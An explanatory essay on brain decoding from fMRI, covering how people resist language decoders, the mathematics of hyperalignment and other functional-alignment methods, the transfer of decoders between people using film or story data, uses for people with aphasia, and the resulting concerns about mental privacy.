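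In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger group using electrical and magnetic recordings instead of fMRI. The 723 participants read or listened to five million words in total, and decoding accuracy rose consistently with the amount of data. These signals follow brain activity much faster than blood flow does but locate it less precisely, so the result can't show whether hundreds of fMRI participants would help.

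### Resisting the decoder

The second cooperation test used a working decoder trained on the participant's own data. While a story played, participants either named and imagined animals or silently told themselves a different story. Doctrow reports that the decoder could no longer reproduce the story they were hearing. Tang and colleagues infer that cooperation is necessary both to train and to use a decoder.

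In a related experiment, the researchers played several voices at once and asked participants to attend to a different one on each repeat. The decoder reconstructed the voice they attended to, although all the voices reached their ears every time. The decoder evidently depends on what a person takes in and thinks about, which a demanding mental task changes even if the sound stays the same.

This is strong evidence that people can resist the decoder, but it doesn't show that the decoder requires their cooperation. Most people in a scanner are neither helping nor resisting. In the film experiment, participants only had to watch, and the decoder still picked up some of the content. A person who lies still and pays attention to a story produces the brain activity the decoder uses, whether or not they want it to work. It would be more accurate to conclude that the decoder fails when people actively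 resist. That gives people less protection than a requirement for cooperation would, since resisting takes knowledge and effort.

It is also unclear how long anyone could keep up this resistance. Naming animals for a few minutes is easy, but a hostile examiner could scan someone for hours and wait for their attention to drift. Silently telling a different story is imagined speech, which the same decoder can partly read, so a person who does this to hide what they are hearing may reveal what they made up. Naming animals is safer because it reveals less.

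For now, the scanner probably protects people better than either mental strategy. It is too large to use outside the laboratory, and a person can ruin the recording by moving their head. Doctrow reports that the researchers think their approach could be adapted to more portable equipment, which would remove the size limit and perhaps make head movement less effective. People could still resist mentally, for example by naming animals, but only if they knew that a decoder was in use.

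## Hyperalignment and related methods of functional alignment

When Tang and colleagues tested their language decoder on new people, they matched the brains by anatomy, and the decoder performed poorly. Functional alignment instead assumes that two people who watch the same film go through similar mental states at the same moments. Researchers can then match the brains by their responses, even if those responses occur in different places.

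### One code in different coordinates

In *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) base the method on a definition of the information in a brain region as the similarities and differences among its responses. If a dog and a wolf produce similar patterns in one person and a house produces a very different one, the same should be true of another person, even if different voxels are active. Each person's responses then form roughly the same arrangement of points, plotted on different axes. Haxby and his co-authors call the shared relations "deep structure" and their layout on the cortex "surface structure".

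Researchers can check part of this view without matching any voxels, by comparing the distances between every pair of responses in one brain with the corresponding distances in another. Haxby and his colleagues cite several studies that found these distances to be highly similar across brains. The comparison uses no alignment map, so a map can't have created the similarity.

If the distances matched exactly, a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection, would turn one constellation into the other. Real distances match only roughly, so the aim is to find the rotation that comes closest.

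### Finding the rotation

Suppose two people watch the same scenes. A researcher puts each person's responses in a table, with one row per moment and one column per voxel, and calls the tables A and B. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that brings B as close as possible to A:

minimise ‖BR − A‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all entries. The condition RᵀR = I lets R rotate and reflect the voxel space but not stretch it, so all distances between B's responses stay the same. Because R leaves the size of B unchanged, the expression expands to

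‖BR − A‖² = ‖B‖² + ‖A‖² − 2 tr(RᵀBᵀA)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R is the one that makes tr(RᵀBᵀA) largest. The matrix BᵀA has an entry for every pairing of a voxel in B with a voxel in A, and the entry is large when the two rise and fall together.

The singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix as BᵀA = UΣVᵀ. U and V are rotations or reflections, and Σ has non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this gives

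tr(RᵀBᵀA) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀRᵀU

Z is a product of rotations and reflections, so it is one too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which happens when Z = I and therefore

R = UVᵀ

Schönemann published this solution in 1966 (Andreella, Finos and Lindquist, 2022, *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*). The rows must match in time, but they don't need labels, so the researcher doesn't have to know what any scene shows.

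To use A's decoder on a new response x from brain B, the researcher rotates x with R and then applies the old weights: score = w · (xR) + b.

### A worked example with two voxels

Take three scenes and two brains with two voxels each.

| Scene | Brain A | Brain B | Brain B after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

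A decoder trained on brain A ranks the scenes by the first voxel's response alone. In A, the responses to scenes 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 0 and −2, so the decoder ranks scene 1 first and scene 3 last. In B they are 0, −1 and 1, so the decoder wrongly ranks scene 3 above scene 1.

Multiplying the tables gives

BᵀA = [[−2, −2], [8, 2]]

With two voxels, there is a shortcut to the answer. For a rotation through an angle θ, tr(RᵀBᵀA) works out as (−2 + 2) cos θ + (8 + 2) sin θ, or 10 sin θ. It is largest at 90 degrees, where it equals 10. The best mirror reflection reaches only 7.2. The solution is therefore

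R = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

This R puts B's second voxel in the first position and B's first voxel, with its sign reversed, in the second. The rotated responses (last column of the table) equal A's exactly, so the old decoder ranks all three scenes correctly.

The repair is exact because the example has no noise and the two brains have the same distances between scenes. Scenes 1 and 3, for instance, are 4.1 units apart in both. If noise changed B's recorded response to scene 3 from (1, −2) to (1, −1), the best rotation would be 97 degrees, and the scenes would land at 1.98, 0.12 and −1.12 on the first axis. The decoder would still rank them correctly, but if it flagged every scene below −1.5, it would miss scene 3. Recording more scenes would make the estimate of R more accurate, but each new response would still be noisy.

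Collecting more data doesn't help if the codes differ. If brain B responded identically to scenes 1 and 3, no rotation could separate them, because a rotation can't change the distance between two points. Smaller differences cause fewer errors. If B separates two scenes by half as much as A does, they stay half as far apart after alignment, so noise makes a decoder more likely to confuse them.

### From two brains to a common space

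Haxby and colleagues extended the method to groups in 2011 and called it hyperalignment. They first rotated a second person's responses to match the first person's, then rotated a third person's to match the average of those two, and so on through the group. In a second pass, they rotated each person's original responses to match the group average and then recalculated the average. In the last pass, they found the rotation that best matched each person's responses to this final average and kept it as that person's map into the common space.

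Adding a new participant to an existing common template takes only one more rotation. Michalke (2025), in *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment*, built the template without the test participant and then fitted a single Procrustes map to align that person to it. A decoder trained in the common space can then decode the new participant's data. Another option is to map each training participant directly into the test participant's space, without a template. Barbarant (2025) compared the two approaches in 13 people, where the direct approach takes twelve maps for each person tested.

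The axes of a common space have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space would leave every person matching the average just as well. Andreella and colleagues also point out that the result of hyperalignment depends on the order in which people enter the procedure. Both issues make it harder to interpret a single axis or show it on a brain image. They matter less for decoding, which depends on where the responses lie relative to one another.

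### How much accuracy hyperalignment recovered

In the 2011 study, 21 people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in the scanner. Ten also looked at still pictures from seven categories: male, female, monkey and dog faces, shoes, chairs, and houses. The other eleven saw pictures of six animal species, including ladybugs, mallards and ring-tailed lemurs. Haxby and colleagues used 1,000 voxels from the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that responds to objects and faces.

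They fitted the rotations to responses to the film and used them to align the responses to the still pictures. In a separate test, they fitted the rotations to one half of the film and tried to recognise 18-second segments from the other half. A segment counted as correctly recognised if a person's response to it matched the other people's average response to that segment better than their average response to any of more than 1,000 other segments.

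| What the classifier had to identify | Guessing | Other people's data, anatomical alignment | Other people's data, hyperalignment | The person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segment | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| Face or object, seven categories | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Animal species, six categories | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

In both picture experiments, hyperalignment recovered essentially all the accuracy lost with anatomical alignment. The gain was larger for animal species, presumably because telling species apart depends more on fine detail than telling a face from a house. The classifiers also made similar mistakes whether they learned from the person's own data or from other people's. With hyperaligned data, for example, they couldn't tell male from female faces.

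Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the alignment lost no information. Each within-subject classifier learned from one person's recordings, while each between-subject classifier learned from nine or ten people's, and the extra data could have made up for an imperfect alignment. The researchers had also chosen voxels whose responses to the film were similar across people, which favours transfer. In practice, though, watching a film for two hours replaced the labelled trials that a new person would otherwise have supplied to train a decoder.

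The researchers reduced the common space from 1,000 dimensions to 35 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which responses vary most. Accuracy hardly changed, at 68.3% for film segments, 64.8% for faces and objects and 67.6% for species. Accuracy was still rising when the number of dimensions reached 20, so a few broad contrasts, such as faces against places, could not have produced these results.

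### Maps that bend the rules of rotation

Fewer dimensions can also help to remove noise. In 2015, Chen and colleagues introduced the shared response model, which fixes a small number of dimensions, k, from the start. For each person i, it approximates the recordings as

Xᵢ ≈ WᵢS, with WᵢᵀWᵢ = I

Here Xᵢ has one row per voxel and one column per time point. S contains k time courses that everyone shares, and each column of Wᵢ shows how one of them is spread over person i's voxels. These columns are orthonormal, so each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Chen's full version also treats the shared responses and the noise as random variables.

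A simple way to fit the model is to alternate between two steps. With S held fixed, finding each Wᵢ is another Procrustes problem. With every Wᵢ held fixed, the best S is the average of WᵢᵀXᵢ over participants. To add a new participant who has watched the same film, a researcher keeps S and solves for one new W. Multiplying that person's later recordings by Wᵀ then gives k numbers per image, which a decoder trained on the reference participants can take as input.

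Dropping dimensions changes the distances between responses, which a full rotation would preserve. Haxby and colleagues (2020) report that this appears to filter out noise and reduce overfitting. Dropping dimensions also removes anything peculiar to one person, so a decoder for a trait or habit that few others share might lose its signal.

Canonical correlation analysis relaxes the rotation in a different way. It finds weighted sums of voxels that are as highly correlated between people as possible. *Supervised Hyperalignment for multi-subject fMRI data alignment* (Yousefnezhad, Selvitella and colleagues, 2020) shows that this method is closely related to hyperalignment. Both make BR and A agree under a condition of the form RᵀCR = I. In hyperalignment, C is the identity matrix, so R is a rotation. In canonical correlation analysis, C is the covariance of the person's own voxels, so R may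 stretch weak signals until they count as much as strong ones. This can strengthen a faint signal that people share, but it can just as easily amplify noise. Haxby and his co-authors found that loosening the rotation slightly improved decoding, but also that methods which mostly preserve distances tend to work better on new data.

Optimal transport is stricter in that it doesn't allow negative weights. It distributes a fixed weight from each voxel in one brain among voxels in the other, choosing the distribution that minimizes the total weighted difference between the responses of matched voxels. In the worked example, B's second voxel responds exactly as A's first does, so the method would match those two. That would leave B's first voxel to be matched with A's second, which responds in the opposite way. The decoder that reads A's first voxel would work, but one that reads A's second would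 give reversed answers.

Whether that restriction is a weakness depends on the brain. A Procrustes map can reverse signs, so it treats a voxel whose activity rises in certain scenes and one whose activity falls in the same scenes as equally good matches. Reversing the sign is mathematically convenient, but it is hard to interpret as tissue with the same function in a different place.

### Keeping matched voxels close together

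A rotation can mix voxels from anywhere in the data. Within a small region that may be harmless, but over the whole cortex it could match part of one person's visual cortex to part of another's frontal lobe because the activity in the two areas happened to coincide. The computation also becomes impractical, since BᵀA would have about 3.5 billion entries for the 59,412 points commonly used to cover the cortex.

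Searchlight hyperalignment deals with both problems by fitting many small rotations. *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* describes one version. It centres a sphere with a 10 mm radius on each of the 59,412 points and fits a separate map inside each sphere for every participant. The software then combines the overlapping maps into one for the whole cortex. The combined map mixes only nearby points, but it is not a true rotation, so it preserves distances only approximately. Researchers also have to choose the size of the spheres. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* used 20 mm, and according to Haxby and his co-authors, nobody had systematically examined which size works best.

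Piecewise alignment is simpler. It divides the cortex into non-overlapping regions and fits one map in each. Every map can be a true rotation, but voxels on opposite sides of a border can't be matched, even if they are neighbours.

Andreella and her co-authors replace these borders with a gradual penalty. Their method, ProMises, begins with a matrix F that describes how close each pair of voxels is. The entry for voxels i and j is e to the power −dᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, so it equals 1 for a voxel paired with itself and shrinks towards zero for distant pairs. The solution is R = UVᵀ as before, but U and V now come from the decomposition of

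BᵀA + kF

with the group average in place of A when there are many people. Here k is the strength of the preference for nearby voxels, not a number of dimensions. At k = 0 the method is ordinary Procrustes alignment, and with a very large k it leaves the voxels almost where they were. F also gives the problem a single solution, which removes the dependence on the order of participants. In tests on four fMRI datasets, ProMises classified responses across people more accurately than standard hyperalignment.

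The preference for nearby voxels is wrong in the worked example. With the two voxels one unit apart and k set to 5, the best rotation falls from 90 to 45 degrees. The scenes then land at 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71 on the first axis, so the decoder can no longer separate scenes 2 and 3. The preference helps only if anatomical alignment was already roughly right, which Andreella and her co-authors state as an assumption.

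### A benchmark of the methods

Because each variant was tested by its inventors, an independent comparison is more informative. In *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding*, Bazeille, DuPre and colleagues (2021) compared five methods on four public datasets, although two of the five were extensions they had developed themselves. Four of the methods were piecewise Procrustes, searchlight Procrustes, piecewise optimal transport and a piecewise shared response model. The fifth, intra-subject alignment, learns relations between datasets within each person instead of maps between people. For each method, they measured how well a decoder trained on some people worked on another.

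The shared response model and optimal transport gave the largest gains, both within single regions and across the whole brain. Piecewise alignment was more accurate than searchlight alignment and much faster. The ranking of the top two methods is uncertain, because in an earlier version of the paper the shared response model came first within a region and optimal transport came first for the whole brain. According to both versions, the best method depends on the research context.

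The best methods in the benchmark recovered half of the signal lost with anatomical alignment. For example, if a decoder were right 80% of the time on its own participant and 60% of the time on an anatomically aligned one, functional alignment would raise the 60% to about 70%. The 2011 study found full recovery, but the benchmark is probably a better guide to what to expect because it covered several datasets and the whole brain. The 2011 study used voxels selected for their similarity across people, from an area that responds strongly to what is on the screen.

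Recovering half of the loss could matter a great deal for a strong decoder but very little for a weak one. If an intention decoder with 60% accuracy fell to 56% under anatomical alignment, as estimated earlier from the results on faces and objects, recovering half the loss would bring it to 58%. Detecting that improvement would take a large study.

In more recent results, functional alignment also outperformed anatomical alignment, but hyperalignment was not the best functional method. Michalke trained classifiers to tell whether a person was processing a function word, such as "the", or a content word, such as "house". Accuracy was 50.8% with anatomical alignment, barely above guessing, and 61.1% with hyperalignment. Two other functional methods, one of them a form of canonical correlation analysis, reached about 64%. Michalke validated hyperalignment differently from the other methods,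 which may explain part of the three-point difference.

### Agreement that the map creates

A map with enough adjustable parameters can make two brains look alike even when they have nothing in common. A rotation of 500 voxels, the number the 2011 study used in each hemisphere, has 124,750 adjustable angles. Two recordings of random noise, each with 500 voxels and the film's 2,205 time points, would correlate at about 0.4 after the best possible rotation. The correlation would be higher with a shorter film, because the rotation would have fewer time points to fit.

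The danger is greater for maps that can stretch the data. *Graph-Based Decoding Model for Functional Alignment of Unaligned fMRI Data* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) explains that because a scan usually has far more voxels than time points, a map can perfectly align the samples it was fitted to. Such a fit is not evidence that the brains share a code. To avoid this problem, the paper's method maps each person's samples into a separate feature space, which is assumed to have few dimensions.

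The remedy is to test the map on recordings that weren't used to fit it. A rotation fitted to noise would not bring two new recordings of noise any closer together. This check is now routine. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* fitted its maps to three of four scanning runs of a nature documentary and tested them on the fourth. *A cortical surface template for human neuroscience* fitted on the first half of a film and tested on the second. Chance agreement can't explain the 70.6% accuracy on film segments in the 2011 study, because the researchers tested on the half of the film that they hadn't used to fit the rotations or choose voxels.

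It is harder to show that people share a code in the strong sense that Haxby and his co-authors intend, because a sufficiently flexible map could translate between two brains even if they represented the same scenes differently. A rotation can succeed only if the distances already match fairly well, so the success of Procrustes alignment is better evidence for a shared code than the success of a looser map. The distinction matters less for reusing a decoder, because a map that works reliably on new data is useful even if the two codes differ.

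### Alignment without a shared film

Standard hyperalignment requires all participants to see the same things in the same order, because row 500 of one person's data table has to correspond to row 500 of another's. Recordings often don't meet this condition. Researchers can reorder or cut the data to make the rows match, but Li et al. warn that this loses information.

Their own method replaces matching rows with a graph, a table of how similar any two samples should be, whether they came from the same person or different people. The map then brings similar samples together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. The similarities can come from category labels such as "dog", so two people can be aligned even if they saw different dogs. In experiments on five datasets, the method beat several established methods on synchronised recordings and also worked on unsynchronised recordings.

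Yousefnezhad and his co-authors use labels even when the recordings are synchronised. Their supervised version of hyperalignment brings together different people's responses to the same category and separates responses to different categories. It performed up to 19% better than earlier methods when there were several categories. But a transferred decoder is supposed to make labels for the new participant unnecessary, and if a researcher has enough of them to fit an alignment map, it may be simpler to train a new decoder.

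Connectivity hyperalignment needs neither shared stimuli nor labels. It describes each point on the cortex by how closely its activity follows that of other brain regions, rather than by its response to each moment of a film. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* divides the cortex into 360 regions, averages the activity in each, and describes each of the 59,412 points by its correlations with those averages. These correlations replace time points as the rows of the table, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The rows correspond across people because the regions do, so participants can lie at rest during the scan, as they did for one of the study's two sets of maps.

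Even a resting scan from a medical study could therefore provide the data for an alignment map. Such a map may not be good enough for a language decoder, since connections and responses may not line up in the same way. Some researchers combine connectivity and response data. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions* built its maps from both connectivity and responses to an hour of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, then applied them to data from a different experiment.

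### Content that the film doesn't cover

An alignment map is fitted only to the responses that its stimuli produce. Suppose the two people in the worked example had seen only scene 1. The correct rotation takes B's response (0, 2) to A's (2, 0), but so does the mirror reflection [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which sends B's response to scene 2 to (0, −1) instead of (0, 1). One scene leaves one dimension undetermined, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions, a few kinds of picture leave most of them undetermined.

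Haxby and colleagues found this effect when they fitted rotations to still pictures instead of the film. The new maps worked well on pictures of the same kind, and for animal species they were more accurate than the film's maps (76.2% compared with 68.0%). But on film segments, maps fitted to faces and objects gave 17.6% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for maps fitted to the film in the same ten people. Maps fitted to the animal pictures gave 28.3%, compared with 74.9%. The best material for alignment is therefore either very varied or very similar to what the decoder will be used on.

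To test whether the film worked for the pictures only because it contained similar things, the researchers removed every moment in which a monkey, dog, insect or bird appeared, along with the following 30 seconds, and refitted the maps. Accuracy was practically unchanged, at 65.0% for faces and objects and 67.1% for species. The maps evidently captured something more general than how each brain responds to particular animals.

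This evidence is convincing for what people see, but it leaves open whether the method works for what they intend. All three datasets were visual, and the voxels came from an area that specialises in vision. The early signals of whether someone intended to add or subtract came from frontal cortex, where a film might evoke quite different responses in two viewers. Watching a film also doesn't require choosing between adding and subtracting. If nothing in the film drives activity along the direction that separates the two intentions, it provides no data for aligning that direction between people.

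A researcher could instead tell participants to add on some trials and subtract on others, in the same order for everyone, and fit the maps to those recordings. The researcher could then test whether the maps also align the patterns recorded when people choose freely. This would work only if instructed and freely chosen intentions produce similar enough brain activity, which the researcher could first check within a single person.

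## Decoders carried to a new person through alignment

In 2024, Tang and Huth replaced the language decoder's anatomical matching with a map fitted to brain responses. With this map, a decoder trained on one person's brain could recover the gist of a story another person was hearing, even when the only data from the new person were about an hour of responses to silent films. Researchers who decode images have cut scanning time in a similar way, and some are now trying to decode without any earlier recordings from the new person.

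### Translating one brain's responses into another's

Three people took part in the 2024 experiment. Each served in turn as the new participant, with the other two as references. The researchers trained the reference decoders using ten hours of stories. For alignment, they recorded responses to 320 minutes of stories and 70 minutes of silent films, then used varying amounts of each.

Tang and Huth call their map a converter. Let G be a table of the new participant's responses to a film, with one row per image and one column per voxel, and let R be the reference participant's table for the same film. The converter is the matrix C that brings GC as close as possible to R:

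minimise ‖GC − R‖²

Each column of C predicts one reference voxel from a weighted sum of the new participant's voxels. Unlike a Procrustes rotation, C can stretch the data as well as rotate it.

When the new participant later hears a story, the researchers multiply each recorded image by C to estimate how the reference participant's brain would have responded. The reference decoder then turns this estimate into text with the same beam search as before. Tang and Huth did this with both reference participants and combined the two decoders' predictions to reduce the effect of either person's peculiarities.

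They tested the decoders on a story they hadn't used for training or alignment, and scored the decoded text with BERTScore, which gives credit for paraphrases. The table shows how far above chance each decoder scored.

| Decoder | Data from the new participant | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the participant | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 |
| Transferred, aligned with stories | 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 |
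| Transferred, aligned with films | 70 minutes of silent film | 8.3 |

The transferred decoders kept about 60% of the full decoder's advantage over chance with stories and 54% with films. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* understates this substantial loss by describing decoders as only slightly more accurate for the people they were trained on. But few people will lie in a scanner for the ten hours a full decoder needs. The practical alternative is a decoder trained from scratch on the same short recording, and the transferred decoders beat it with both stories and films.

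With three participants and one test story, the small gap between stories and films could easily be due to chance. The comparison with decoders trained from scratch on film data also slightly favours transfer, because silent films have no words to train on. The researchers had to use transcripts of the audio descriptions made for blind viewers, which cover only part of what is on the screen.

The full article, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2025), followed a year later and again found that the decoded words were related in meaning to the story, even after alignment with films alone. Live Science quotes a passage in which the narrator says she works as a waitress in an ice cream parlour and doesn't know where she wants to be, only that it isn't there. The film-aligned decoder produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed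 by a complaint about taking orders. This output keeps the job and the discontent but omits the ice cream.

### Why an hour of film can stand in for hours of stories

The new person needs to supply only a little data, even though C has a weight for every pair of voxels and is far larger than the encoding model it replaces. Tang and Huth (2026) explain why in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*. They run the map in the opposite direction, from the reference participants to the new one, which gives an encoding model that predicts the new participant's responses from words. The language decoder depends on a model of this kind.

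Let X be a table of numerical descriptions of the words in a story. An encoding model trained only on the new participant's short recording has the weights

β = X_short⁺ G_short

where the plus sign marks the regularised inverse that ridge regression uses. The transferred model is the reference participants' encoding model multiplied by the map, and written out in full it is

β = (X_long⁺ R_long)(R_short⁺ G_short)

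Both formulas use only G_short from the new participant. In the first, the researchers have to use the few words in the short recording to work out what each voxel responds to. In the second, they take the relation between words and brain activity from the long reference recordings, and use the short recording only to find which reference voxels respond like each of the new participant's voxels.

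Suppose the alignment film has no waitress in it. A model trained on the film alone has little basis for predicting how a voxel in the new participant responds to the word "waitress". But if that voxel's activity rises and falls with that of reference voxels that respond to people and their work, the transferred model predicts that it will respond to "waitress" as they do.

The 2026 study tested this in four people, who again took turns as the new participant. For each voxel, the researchers used the transferred model to simulate responses to 10,470 words and listed the 20 words with the highest response. They did the same with a model trained on five hours of that participant's responses to different stories. The transferred model's lists could share more than 10% of their words with the lists from the participant's own model, compared with 0.19% for random lists. The test is strict because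 related words, such as "mother" and "sister", don't count as matches.

With 24 minutes of stories, a model trained only on the participant's own data labelled several regions only as "social", while the five-hour model divided them among social, mental, violent and personal concepts. The transferred model recovered most of these divisions. The transferred model's advantage shrank as the participant supplied more stories, but it was still ahead after more than three hours. With films, the advantage didn't shrink.

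More hours of data from each reference participant also helped, as did more reference participants, though the second added more than the third. In *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, adding people hardly improved the decoder, but everyone in that study had already supplied hours of their own data. The 2026 results show that other people's data helps less as a person's own data accumulates, so someone who can provide only half an hour has much more to gain from it.

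### People with aphasia

Tang and Huth developed the method for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Many people with aphasia have trouble understanding speech as well as producing it, so listening to hours of podcasts is a poor way to train their decoder. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) describes the alternative, which is to watch about an hour of short silent videos, such as Pixar films.

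A stroke also destroys tissue. To imitate this, the 2025 article removed regions from healthy participants' data before fitting the map, and found that the transferred decoders didn't depend on any single region. This is encouraging, but the surviving tissue may reorganise after a stroke, which deleting data doesn't imitate.

Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, then scanned two people with aphasia. One mainly had trouble producing language, and the other had severe difficulty with both production and comprehension. Decoders transferred from three healthy people recovered the gist of new films and stories. In undamaged regions, concepts were laid out much as they were in the healthy participants, and the alignment depends on this similarity. The researchers aligned the patients using three hours of stories as well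 as an hour of film, so the result doesn't show that film alone is enough for a patient.

Differences in comprehension are a larger worry because they can distort the map. If the new participant follows less of a story than the reference participants did, their brain responses at the same moment will differ for reasons unrelated to how their brains are organised. Tang and Huth advise choosing material that both understand equally well, which is another reason to use silent films. They had only four healthy participants, three men and a woman aged 22 to 38, and they recommend a larger and more varied reference group before anyone uses the method on new populations.

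### Image decoders trained on several people

Image decoding has moved from mapping between two brains to training networks on data from many people. *Aligning brain functions boosts the decoding of visual semantics in novel subjects* (2023) aligned people's brains using their responses to videos and still images. This improved decoding in a new person by up to 75% over anatomical alignment. It also beat a decoder trained on the new person alone when less than 100 minutes of their data was available. The same year, Ferrante, Boccato and colleagues compared simple alignment methods in *Through Their Eyes*, using 982 pictures that all their participants had seen. Ridge regression did best, and its results were comparable to those of decoders trained on one person.

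Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) trained one model, *MindEye2*, on brain scans from seven people who had each looked at thousands of pictures. Each person has a separate linear layer that maps their voxel activity into a shared space. A nonlinear network, shared by everyone, then turns this into a numerical description of the picture, and an image generator produces a picture from the description. To add an eighth person, the researchers fit a new linear layer and fine-tune the network on one hour of that person's scans instead of 40.

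How much accuracy the decoder loses with one hour of data instead of 40 depends on the test. When it had to pick the picture someone had seen out of 300, it was right 98.8% of the time with all the data and 79.0% with one hour, compared with 0.3% for guessing. On one measure of the redrawn pictures, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy fell from 93% to 79%. So an hour is enough to identify most pictures from a list of 300, but reconstruction loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

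Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) used *Brain-IT*, which groups voxels into functional clusters that all participants share, to narrow the gap. With one hour of data from a new person, they report results comparable to those of earlier methods trained on 40 hours. They compare it with older systems, not with *Brain-IT* trained on 40 hours, so part of the gain comes from a better decoder.

*ZEBRA* (2025) does not need even the hour of data from the new person. During training, a second network learns to identify whose brain a recording came from, and the decoder learns to discard the information that makes this possible while keeping what relates to the picture. The researchers report that, without any fitting to a new person, it performs comparably to fully fine-tuned models on several measures. With no earlier responses to align, a decoder like this has to rely largely on anatomy to match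 one brain's voxels to another's. Haxby and colleagues lost much of their accuracy when they matched brains by anatomy, but their classifiers learned from only about ten people and had no way to find signals that remain useful when the match is rough.

A similar attempt for language would need recordings from many people. Wang (2025) has started to pool them by mapping data from 159 participants, four languages and several kinds of recording into the semantic space of a multilingual language model. Because this common space comes from a language model instead of another person's brain, participants don't need to have heard the same story.

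### From one kind of content to another

The film experiments are the clearest test of whether a map fitted on one kind of content works for another. In the 2024 results, replacing a person's own ten-hour decoder with a transferred one lowered the score by 6.1 standard deviations, and fitting the map on silent films instead of stories lowered it by only another 0.9. Such a small loss is unusual. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* surveys decoders tested on a modality they weren't trained on and reports that they always do worse than decoders tested on their training modality. Tang and Huth avoid most of that loss because their decoder is both trained and tested on speech, and only the map comes from film.

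The map works better in some cortical regions than in others. In the 2025 article, alignment accuracy was similar with stories and films in most regions. In the 2026 study, the models transferred through film differed from the participants' own story-trained models mainly in visual and auditory cortex, as one would expect when one set of recordings involves pictures and the other sound.

Huth concludes that the decoder reads "something above the level of language", according to Airhart. Yukiyasu Kamitani, a neuroscientist at Kyoto University who wasn't involved, told Live Science much the same. The reviewers of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* raise a simpler possibility about that study. People may picture a scene as they read about it, or silently describe a picture to themselves, and either habit would produce overlapping brain activity without any abstract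 code. A viewer who silently narrates a Pixar film would supply language data after all. The decoder works for a healthy person under either explanation, but the difference matters for someone who has lost the ability to narrate. The result from the patient with severe aphasia is some evidence against the simpler explanation, but it can't rule it out, because it is a single case and the decoder was aligned partly with stories.

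A map may not require everyone to watch the same film. *Cross-movie prediction of individualized functional topography* used connectivity hyperalignment on four datasets with three different films and three scanners to predict where a person's brain responds to categories such as faces. The predictions were as good when the reference participants had watched a different film than the new person. Locating such regions is much easier than decoding sentences, so it is still unknown whether a language decoder could be transferred this way.

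Imagined content is a harder test of transfer than perceived content. In *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke*, Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2026) generated word sequences that could describe what patients were hearing about, seeing or imagining. If these decoders came from healthy people, as in the 2025 study of two patients, then a map fitted on perceived content also worked to some extent for imagined content. This is the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether decoding of imagined content transfers between people.

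The other evidence comes from decoders used on the same person they were trained on. *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) trained decoders on brain activity from people watching videos, and the same method could then describe videos they were recalling from memory. Results from brain implants are less consistent. Zimmer (2025) reports that researchers tested an implant decoder on inner speech before training it on any. It did little better than guessing for one participant, but chose the right word more than 70% of the time for another. Training it on inner speech improved its performance significantly, including for the first participant. A map between brains can't be expected to fix a decoder's failure to transfer from one kind of speech to another within a single brain.

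None of these experiments used a map fitted on perception to decode a private decision. The language results offer only limited encouragement, because films and stories share people, places and events, which a choice between adding and subtracting doesn't involve. Tang and Huth's voxel selection would be another obstacle. In 2026, they kept only the 10,000 voxels in each reference participant that the encoding model predicted best from the words of a story. This would probably exclude a patch of frontal cortex that encoded a person's intention but wasn't involved in following stories, so a researcher would have to choose the voxels differently.

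### What remains of the need for cooperation

Tang and his co-authors concluded from the 2023 experiments that a decoder requires cooperation both in training and in use. News reports inferred from this that a decoder can work only for the person it was trained on, a claim that the later results overturn. The later results also weaken the protection that came from the effort of training, because a new person can now watch an hour of film instead of listening to 16 hours of stories, and doesn't have to understand the language that the decoder will produce.

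Tang and Huth acknowledged in 2024 that this has consequences for privacy. They write that alignment data still comes from a cooperative participant, but using one kind of stimulus for alignment and another for decoding can "obscure the relationship" between what someone provides and what others can decode. A person who agrees to have their brain responses to a cartoon recorded has little reason to think they are helping to train a language decoder. Tang and Huth call for more awareness of how brain data can be used, and for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy.

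The problem also affects existing recordings. A laboratory that already has someone's responses to a film could show the same film to its own reference participants years later and fit the map without any further participation from that person. It would still need to scan the person again to decode anything new.

The need for that scan is the part of the 2023 conclusion that still holds. The person must lie still in a large machine and pay attention to something, both during alignment and when the decoder is in use. Airhart reports that the improved system works only with willing participants, and that the results become unusable if someone later resists by thinking of other things. Alignment may make resistance more effective, because a person who lets their mind wander during the film also spoils the map.

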